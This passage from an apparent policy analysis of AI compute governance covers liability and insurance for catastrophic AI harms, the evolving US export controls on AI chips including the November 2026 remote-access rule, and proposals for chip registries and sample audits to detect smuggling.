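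### The case for liability and insurance

Supporters of liability know about judgment-proof firms, and have proposed several ways to make developers take account of harm they couldn't pay for.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has written about using tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to reduce catastrophic AI risk. According to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones.

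For example, suppose that skipping the $50 million precaution also creates a 1% chance of a smaller accident costing $1 billion. The developer with $20 billion expects to pay only $20 million of the $200 million in expected catastrophic harm, which leaves $180 million unpaid. If the smaller accident happened, a court could add $18 billion in punitive damages, which at a 1% chance adds the missing $180 million to the developer's expected bill. The developer has enough money to pay the full $19 billion, so the threat of these damages makes the precaution well worth buying.

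*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that nobody has used punitive damages this way, and that doing so might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. It would also require a major change across tort law. Juries would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. And if a danger produces no smaller accidents, courts would have no cases in which to award the damages.

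Compulsory insurance is a more familiar solution. *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), a reply to *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, defends measures that act after the fact, including compulsory insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies the model of the nuclear power industry to AI. Developers of leading models would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. They alone would be liable, up to a limit, and they would have to carry insurance.

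If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $200 billion, a fair premium for the 0.1% risk would be $200 million. An insurer that could verify the precaution would stop charging for that risk, so the developer would spend $50 million to save $200 million. An insurer that couldn't verify it would have to charge the same either way, so the developer would skip the precaution. Shavell points out that compulsory insurance can then make things worse, because a fully insured firm no longer risks even its own assets.

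Much therefore depends on what insurers can observe. Trout expects them to model the risks, monitor developers, advise developers on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation. Insurers would thus do some of a regulator's work before any accident. Compulsory insurance is itself an ex ante measure if a developer can't begin training without a policy, even though the insurer pays out only after the harm.

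The limit on liability is a weakness, at least for the largest risks. With a limit of $20 billion, the developer would again expect to pay only $20 million for the $200 billion accident. Trout says liability and insurance are not a substitute for regulation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge according to risk, but acknowledges that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

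Ordinary insurance may be good enough for the AI losses that have occurred so far. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of them. This is encouraging for everyday harms, but it is little evidence that anyone would sell $200 billion of cover.

Another option is to make richer companies share the liability. Shavell suggests this for companies that have assets of their own and some control over whoever causes the harm. Large compute providers meet both conditions when they rent chips to a developer, and Sastry and colleagues raise the idea of holding them partly liable if their efforts to identify and stop misuse are lax. Providers would then have a financial reason to check their customers properly. Shared liability of this kind doesn't help with developers that own their chips.

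### The cost of blocking harmless work

Preventive rules also apply to people who would never have caused harm. Suppose the government requires every developer above a compute threshold to take the $50 million precaution. The precaution produces a net benefit of $150 million when a dangerous developer takes it and wastes $50 million when a harmless one does. The rule breaks even when it covers three harmless developers for every dangerous one. With ten harmless developers for every dangerous one, it loses $350 million per dangerous developer.

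The result is just as sensitive to the probability of the accident. If the chance is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the precaution costs $50 million and prevents only $20 million in expected harm. Nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the probability, so supporters of prevention are relying on judgement. But insurers and courts would have the same problem when setting premiums or punitive damages.

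Some drawbacks are harder to quantify. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that digital technology has contributed so much to economic growth partly because people can usually put computers to new uses without asking permission. They also worry that a government with authority over large amounts of compute could abuse that authority, and that companies could influence the rules for their own benefit.

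Compute rules can be narrow. By one estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules that cover only large quantities of them leave almost all other computing unaffected. But as ordinary AI projects use more compute, a fixed threshold will cover more of them and may affect more harmless developers.

A further reply is that a regulator can correct some mistakes more easily than others. A regulator that wrongly delays a harmless model can approve it later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a reasonable argument for some caution, though delay also harms people if the model would have helped to develop a medicine.

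### Which harms justify compute controls

Sastry and colleagues accept much of the case against broad controls. They recommend controls on compute, which are blunt and act many steps before any harm, only for risks where prevention is justified. Their main test is whether the harm would be so large that nobody could compensate for it afterwards. They say catastrophic risks and risks to national security often meet this test.

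For national security, the low chance of a successful lawsuit justifies requiring export licences, as does the size of the possible harm. If a foreign army uses American chips to design weapons, an American court can't realistically make it pay, even for damage it could easily afford. The test for compute controls should therefore include both of Shavell's reasons for prevention: whether the responsible party could pay, and whether anyone could make it pay.

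The table applies this wider test to five kinds of harm. The answers are judgements, and the details of a case could change them.

| Harm | Could the party responsible pay? | Could victims make it pay? | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business loses money because of an AI system's faulty code | Usually | Usually | Liability |
| A model under test breaks into one company's servers | Usually | Yes, if the company can trace the attack | Liability, plus security rules for testing |
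| AI systems cause small losses to millions of people | Often | Rarely, since few would sue | Safety or consumer rules for all such systems, whatever their compute |
| A foreign army uses imported chips to design weapons | Possibly | No | Export licences |
| Someone uses stolen weights to create a dangerous pathogen | No | Unlikely | Security and oversight from the start of training, with compute controls if the model needs a large training run |

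## Controlling who may buy or rent AI chips

A government that wants to keep AI chips away from a foreign army needs a rule that a seller's staff can apply to each order. The rule has to specify which chips it covers, which users or uses are forbidden, the test for granting a licence, and how much the seller must find out about the buyer. The United States has changed all four since 2022, often because buyers had found legal ways around the previous version.

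### The US rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first version of the US export rule defined the restricted chips too narrowly. In October 2022, the US began to require a licence to send certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to China, according to Holland & Knight's *Commerce Department Rolls Out Measures To Strengthen Export Controls On China* (2022). A chip needed a licence only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800, which had slower connections than its best chips, and sold them to China without a licence.

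A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and applied the rule to any chip that exceeded a limit on either speed or "performance density", according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Performance density is speed relative to the chip's area. Limiting it stops a manufacturer from selling several small chips that together match a forbidden large one.

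The 2023 rule also widened the definition of a forbidden user. A control based only on destination doesn't stop a Chinese company from taking delivery at a subsidiary in Singapore, so the new test was whether a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. Group D:5 is the US list of 22 countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. Companies that meet this test are called "restricted companies" here.

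Officials judge licence applications under a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case by case. In 2023 exporters had to apply for licences to ship to both China and countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but officials applied a presumption of denial to China and a presumption of approval to most buyers in the other countries.

The 2023 rule didn't clearly cover renting. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad lawfully. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there served customers in China.

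In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one rented compute to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have informed the government without blocking any customers. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a way for foreign data centres to get approval in advance, so that their suppliers wouldn't need a licence for each shipment.

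The most ambitious attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. The main exceptions, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), were that eighteen allies and partners could receive chips freely, many other countries had national caps, and small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year needed no licence. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the new administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

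Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that the government was still imposing many of the same customer checks through agreements with particular countries or in individual cases. These conditions apply before the transfer, but a company planning a data centre can't look them up in advance as it could a general rule.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the controls by moving some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These include the H200, which has the H100's processing speed but better memory. The exporter has to show, among other things, that sales to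 China won't delay American orders.

### The November 2026 rule

The government finally dealt with renting in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies must comply with an interim final rule while the public can still comment on it, and the comment period for this one ends on 19 January 2027.

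The rule adds an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on how the chips will be used after delivery. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. Officials will judge applications case by case.

If a data centre in Japan rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company, the chips' combined TPP is about 7.9 million, below the threshold. If the company's Singapore subsidiary then rents another 300 from the same data centre, the total rises to about 12.7 million, and anyone who knowingly ships advanced chips to that data centre needs a licence.

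According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the threshold by having a Singaporean developer rent the chips for it.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The government considers diversion more likely in these countries. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The bureau can add countries to the list, and it warns that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

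The table applies both parts of the rule to seven situations in which a data centre wants to buy more advanced chips. It assumes that the seller knows the facts.

| What the data centre does | Licence under the new rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large centre in Japan rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company | No | 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold |
| The same centre rents 300 more to the company's Singapore subsidiary | Yes | Both have the same Chinese parent, and the total is 12.7 million TPP |
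| A centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean developer that trains a model for a Chinese company | Yes | The control covers indirect access |
| A centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer, only to recommend products | No, if the seller files a report | The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems" |
| A centre in Texas rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No | Chips that stay in the United States are not exports |
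| A Malaysian company's centre in Malaysia serves only local banks | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American company's centre in Malaysia serves only that company | No, if the supplier files monthly reports | The buyer has its headquarters in the United States |

The rule restricts a Chinese company that rents American chips in Norway but not one that rents them in Texas, because export law governs goods that leave the country. American officials could more easily inspect the data centre in Texas, but the compute is equally useful to the customer in both places.

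The rule also addresses companies that design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. It gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from such a designer falls outside the controls. Otherwise a restricted company that could neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips might order its own from a factory such as TSMC.

### What 12 million TPP can do

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five racks of 72 B200s each, according to National Law Review. The threshold is less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, but that rule counted chips shipped to a customer in a year, while the new rule counts computing power available to restricted companies at any one time.

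Dividing 12 million by 16 gives the chips' combined peak speed at 16 bits: 750,000 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that peak, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. A developer that wants to compete with the leading companies can't wait that long, so the threshold restricts training at the frontier.

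The limit restricts smaller runs much less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours in total, which took roughly two months. The same number of chip-hours would take about five months on 758 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest openly available models when it came out, and a company could repeat the run today while renting just under the limit.

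A company could also rent from several providers. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as separate sites that share resources and workloads, so an operator can't split one cluster between two buildings to stay under the threshold. But a company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers could apparently run three separate projects without any provider exceeding the threshold.

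It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. WilmerHale describes the total as the access all restricted companies receive there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as compute for a single restricted company. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, the data centre is over the limit on the first reading and far below it on the second. The first seems closer to the wording of the licence requirement, which refers to "companies", but the bureau could settle this with one sentence in the final rule.

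### The seller's duty to inquire

The end-use control applies only if the seller has "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability that the prohibited use will occur. On its own, this test gives sellers a reason not to ask buyers questions, since the answers might prevent the sale.

The rule is meant to remove this incentive. The seller must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use. The seller must then either resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence.

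This lets the government get information with little effort, because the seller and the data centre do the work, and both want the sale to go ahead. It works best when a data centre would otherwise withhold information. A data centre that gives false answers supported by convincing documents may still get its chips, and the seller has a defence if it had no reason to doubt the answers.

The licence test depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the seller also has to ask about any ownership or control. A Malaysian start-up with one Chinese investor may not need a licence, but a cautious seller could still turn down the data centre that serves it. Sellers lose little by refusing a small customer and could face a large penalty for supplying the wrong one.

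Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that a data centre operator's existing contracts may not entitle it to information about its customers' customers. An operator willing to provide this information would first have to renegotiate, and a customer that can rent elsewhere could refuse.

### Chips that are already installed

The November rule is meant to control chips even after they arrive, when most export controls have little effect. Suppose a data centre buys 1,000 H100s to serve local banks, and two years later the banks leave and a Chinese company wants to rent all the chips. The chips haven't moved or changed owner, but the bureau treats the change of use as a "transfer" within the country. The operator needs a licence before renting them out, even if it wasn't involved in the original import.

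This duty applies after the chip transfer (ex post) but before the new use (ex ante). It fixes a weakness of export licences, which otherwise depend on what the buyer was planning on the day of the sale. But officials are much less likely to notice a new rental contract than a shipment, so the duty relies heavily on operators to report such contracts themselves.

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". This threat is strongest against operators that want to keep buying American chips. The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for existing services, though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

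WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for all of this. The bureau had advised that export rules don't cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hadn't become law when the bureau issued the rule.

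The legal position is probably strongest for new sales, where someone exports a chip and the rule concerns only its intended use. It is weaker for chips already installed, because the operator exports nothing and the bureau has to treat a rental contract as a transfer.

The bureau also claims that some rentals were already illegal. In its view, the 2023 rule required a licence to export chips to a data centre where a restricted company used more than half of the computing power. This older test has no minimum size, so under the bureau's interpretation it would have covered a data centre with 100 H100s that rented 60 to a Chinese company, even though such a data centre is far below 12 million TPP. Companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

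Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims about past deals significant but contestable. The claims undermine the main advantage of an ex ante rule, which is that companies can find out what the law requires before they act.

### What compute providers can do

A chip seller deals with a data centre a few times a year, while the provider that runs it deals with its customers every day. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, set out four roles for providers in AI regulation:

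- securing the models and data on their machines
- keeping records that officials can use
- verifying what customers tell them
- acting against customers who break the rules

A provider already knows who pays the bill, how many chips a customer has reserved, and for how long. A customer who reserves 2,000 chips for two months is more likely to be training a large model than one whose use rises and falls with the working day. The provider can see this without reading the customer's code or data, but it can't tell from billing records alone what the model is for or whether the customer is working for someone else.

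Customer checks work less well when a customer with something to hide can easily rent from a provider in a country without strict checks. The November rule reduces this problem by tying the checks to the supply of American chips, which providers in most countries still want. The 2024 proposal would have applied only to American providers and their foreign resellers.

Governments that host data centres can also help control who uses the chips. Malaysia has advised its data centre operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to seven companies on a US blacklist, including the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). It is much easier for an operator to check a list of names than to work out who ultimately owns a customer, but a company can avoid the list by setting up a new subsidiary.

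All of these checks reduce customers' privacy. A full customer check reveals who owns a company, how much compute it is buying and perhaps what it is building. Under the November rule, the data centre passes some of this information to the chip seller, which has to be able to give it to the US government. A European developer renting in Europe might reasonably object, particularly if the seller also runs a cloud business that competes with the developer's provider.

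A size threshold reduces this burden. A student who rents eight H100s for a weekend uses about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1% of the limit. Providers still have to check some smaller customers, since several might belong to the same parent company. It would be less intrusive for an independent auditor to examine the provider's records and give the seller only a certificate. Officials could then ask for the records when they had a specific suspicion.

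### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon replace some of the bureau's discretion with law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Eastland reported for Bloomberg in December 2026 that the bill also contains provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

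At the time of her report, the leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress hadn't yet passed that package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Two companion bills would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

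The bill would change practice less than its name suggests, at least at first. The January 2026 policy doesn't cover Blackwell chips, so applications to send them to China already face a presumption of denial. But officials can revise their own policy, as they did for the H200, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute. The remote-access provisions could matter more, because they might give the November rule the clear legal basis that WilmerHale says it lacks.

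A fixed ban can become outdated as chips improve. Blackwell is already one generation behind the Vera Rubin chips that Nvidia now sells, and it will be further behind in 18 months. A limit that made sense when Congress wrote it may then block chips that Chinese companies can replace with domestic ones. The January policy's limit of 21,000 TPP is also fixed, but the bureau can change it without a vote in Congress.

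### Granting access instead of denying it

Governments can also influence who develops AI by giving people compute. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public supercomputers and on machines and cloud services donated by companies. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips.

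Schemes that give researchers publicly funded computing time involve much the same decisions as export controls. Officials decide what to offer (usually chip-hours), who is eligible, how to choose between applicants and what to check about them. The main difference is that an exporter applies for permission to make a sale that the buyer will pay for, while a researcher asks the public to pay.

Public programmes that grant access to compute can also attach conditions, such as requiring safety tests or a report on the results before renewing an allocation. They would need no new legal power, since nobody has a right to free compute. But the conditions affect only people who want the compute enough to accept them, so these programmes can help steer research but can do almost nothing to stop a dangerous project that has its own money.

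Scale also limits public computing programmes. Isambard-AI has a total TPP of about 86 million, seven times the November threshold, but OpenAI alone had access to roughly 300 times as much compute at the end of 2025. A public programme of this size can help researchers study existing models and train modest ones, but it can't provide an alternative to the leading developers.

Some measures give one group access to chips by denying it to another. The proposed Gain AI Act would have required manufacturers to offer chips to American companies before selling them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it in 2025, with White House support, and Congress dropped it from that year's defence package. The January 2026 policy's condition on American supply has a similar purpose.

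### Whether denying chips works

The controls have probably left Chinese companies with less compute than they would otherwise have bought. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been a problem for his company, but bans on advanced chips were. He had no obvious reason to make the American policy look effective, though a founder might blame a chip shortage for difficulties that had other causes.

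An effect on the models is harder to show. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The difference in hardware might suggest a much longer delay. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five US hyperscalers owned about fourteen times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. With training compute doubling about every six months, a fourteenfold difference would correspond to almost two years.

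Several factors may explain the smaller gap. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the behaviour of American models. They rent chips abroad and use smuggled ones, neither of which appears in Epoch AI's ownership figures. American companies also divide their chips among many projects and millions of users, so no single training run gets the whole advantage.

This evidence doesn't show how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls, because we can't observe a China that could buy chips freely. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, so Chinese models might have lagged by several months anyway. But the controls had large gaps throughout this period. Developers could lawfully buy H800s until late 2023 and apparently rent better chips abroad until late 2026. The seven-month lag is therefore weak evidence of what tighter controls would do.

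DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which were legal to export to China when Nvidia designed them. Critics of the export controls saw the model as proof that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had built a strong model with relatively little compute. The case shows that the 2022 rules defined the restricted chips poorly, and that efficient methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. It can't show whether DeepSeek would have built a better model with ten times as many chips.

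Nvidia argues that the controls hurt the United States more than China, because the company loses revenue it could spend on research and Chinese programmers get used to writing software for Huawei's chips instead. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50%. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but its prediction about competition from Chinese companies was at least partly right, since Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China.

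By December 2026 Nvidia was losing business in China. Eastland reports that the company had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022 and would have continued whatever the United States did. They also point out that Huawei can gain market share simply because Nvidia sells less, even if Chinese companies end up with fewer and worse chips overall.

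Much of this disagreement depends on what limits Huawei's production. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks buyers, then keeping Nvidia out gives it the customers and money to grow, and Nvidia's objection is strong. If it already sells every chip its factories can make, then it can't replace most of the Nvidia chips kept out of China, and the country has less compute. Huawei has no significant sales outside China, which fits the second explanation better, though foreign buyers may just prefer Nvidia. Even if factories are the limit today, guaranteed customers make it easier for Huawei and its suppliers to pay for new ones, so controls that work for several years could strengthen a competitor in the long run.

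## Tracking chips after they are sold

An export licence is granted before a sale, but smugglers usually divert chips afterwards. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, according to a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Each sale is another chance to divert it, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

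### How many chips go missing

Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. In CNAS (2023), the think tank Center for a New American Security found little smuggling at the time but expected it to grow. The often-repeated figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 comes from a later report, CNAS (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who gave a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

The range is wide because the method multiplies two uncertain numbers, the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China and the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers but spoke to only some of them. The model used ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total, which is close to the published figure.

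Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined this method with one that starts from the exporting side. Epoch AI added up every public smuggling allegation from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the total because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have arrived, then raised it to account for unnoticed smuggling.

The last adjustment, for undetected smuggling, matters most. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of smuggling is detected, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but allowed for rates from 10% to 80%. If investigators had confirmed 150,000 smuggled chips, a 10% detection rate would imply a true total of 1.5 million, and an 80% rate would imply about 190,000.

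| Estimate of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from allegations of diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale estimate uses much of the CNAS method. The combined range is also narrower partly because it averages two uncertain estimates, not because of new evidence.

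Two cases make up almost 90% of the public allegations. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, though in the indictment they explicitly claim that only $510 million worth reached China. In the other, the United States is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, according to Infobae. If the roughly 50,000 missing chips turned out to be outside China, the total of public allegations would fall by about 40%.

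An Nvidia spokesperson said in October 2026 that recent court cases showed diversion of "less than one half of one percent" and described this as negligible next to the compute China already has, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). The percentage is presumably a share of Nvidia's sales, and it leaves out smuggling that hasn't reached a court. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute, which is still small for a company selling worldwide.

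Smuggling can be a major source of compute for China even if it is a minor part of Nvidia's business. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute would be about a third of all the compute in China. Even the amount alleged publicly, if the allegations are true, would equal a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made itself.

### Building a chip registry

Investigators can tell that Megaspeed's chips are missing by comparing what the company imported with what Nvidia found. A chip registry would make this comparison routine by recording which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are.

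A registry's designer first has to decide which chips to include. The simplest choice is to reuse the definition in US export law, so that companies don't have to classify every product twice. But that definition also covers some powerful gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, and a registry of gamers would be intrusive and hard to maintain. The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking chips, left out consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A registry could also exempt consumer cards unless someone collects a large number of them.

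No single company knows a chip's whole history, so several have to file.

| Event | Who files | What goes in the record | What a mismatch might mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Foundry and packaging company | Number of working chips and the designer who ordered them | Chips left the factory unrecorded |
| Issue of identity | Designer | Identity number, model and speed | Someone is using a false or duplicate identity |
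| Assembly | Server manufacturer | Which chips are in which server | Someone removed chips from a server |
| Sale or other transfer | Both seller and buyer | New owner, address and date | One of them invented or hid a sale |
| Installation | Owner | Data centre and its operator | The buyer received the chips but never used them there |
| Scrapping | Owner and recycler | Identity number, date and reason | The owner sold the chips instead |

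The foundry's report is particularly useful because there are so few foundries. It fixes the total, and everyone else's records should then add up:

chips made − chips scrapped = chips held by designers, sellers and owners

Suppose a foundry makes 100,000 chips, recyclers destroy 500, and holders report a total of 97,000. The registry can show which company last reported having each of the other 2,500 chips, but not who has them now.

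Tracking a chip only works if its identity is hard to forge. A smuggler can replace a printed serial number. A better identity is a secret number, or key, that the manufacturer puts inside the chip and that never leaves it. To check the chip, an inspector sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against a certificate from the designer. An old signature can't be reused, because the random number is different each time.

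Nvidia already puts such a certificate in each of its data-centre graphics processors, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). A registry could use these certificates for many chips without waiting for a new generation. If someone extracts a chip's key, the system fails for that chip because another device could then imitate it.

Scrapping needs its own safeguard because an owner could explain a missing chip by claiming it broke and was thrown away. An approved recycler could read each chip's identity before destroying it. If the chip no longer works, the recycler would have to rely on the label and the server's records. The registry would then mark the identity as dead, and any later signature from that chip would be strong evidence of fraud. An owner who reports far more failures than other owners of the same model deserves an inspection.

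### Checking a sample

Inspectors can't examine every chip, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them, the probability that they discover at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of chips are missing and inspectors try to locate 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of those 300 is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of the fleet hardly affects this chance as long as it is much larger than the sample. Dividing 3 by the missing fraction gives the approximate sample size needed for a 95% chance.

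| Share missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one missing | Number missing if the fleet has 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 | 2 million |
| 1% | About 300 | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 2,000 |

The last column shows why 300 checks aren't enough to audit the whole world's chips. There are about 20 million advanced AI chips, so an audit that can rule out losses of 1% could still miss enough chips for several very large training runs. Sampling each large owner's chips separately makes more sense, because smuggling tends to involve many chips from one company. If 37% of a company's chips are missing, as the figures for Megaspeed suggest, checking seven at random gives inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.

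Inspectors must choose the seven chips they check from the list of chips that the company received. If they choose from the racks instead, they will find all seven, no matter how many others are missing. They should also give little or no notice. Otherwise, an owner with two sites could move chips from one to the other, though reading the chips' identities would reveal that the inspectors had seen the same ones twice.

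Errors in the records can create more work for inspectors than smuggling does. If 1% of chips are missing and the registry has the wrong address for another 2%, a sample of 300 will include about three missing chips and six with wrong addresses. Inspectors have to investigate all nine to find out which are missing.

### The partial registries so far

Governments already collect some of these records, but each set covers only part of a chip's life. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that foundries make on chip designers. Foundries that make restricted chips for authorised designers must also report their exports and transfers every quarter, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*. These reports could supply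 the first entries in a registry of those chips, but they don't record which data centre the chips end up in.

At a later stage, suppliers file monthly transaction reports under section 743.10 of the US export regulations. Under the November 2026 rule, these cover only licence-free sales to American-owned companies in Malaysia and the rule's four other high-risk countries. They are more frequent than the foundries' reports but don't show what the buyer does with the chips after the sale.

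Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, its trade minister said in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Power use offers a rough check on the reported imports. The world's AI chips draw about 670 watts per H100-equivalent, so 10,000 H100s in full use should need nearly 7 megawatts. A data centre that reports having that many but draws only 3 megawatts would need to explain the difference.

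Low power use may have an innocent explanation, though, because many chips sit idle. The security firm Lava looked at more than 12,000 graphics processors whose monitoring data was publicly visible in October 2026, and nearly 60% were idle at that moment. Lava warned that its sample didn't represent the industry. Power measurements can't be used to distinguish a smuggler's empty racks from the idle chips of a start-up that bought too many.

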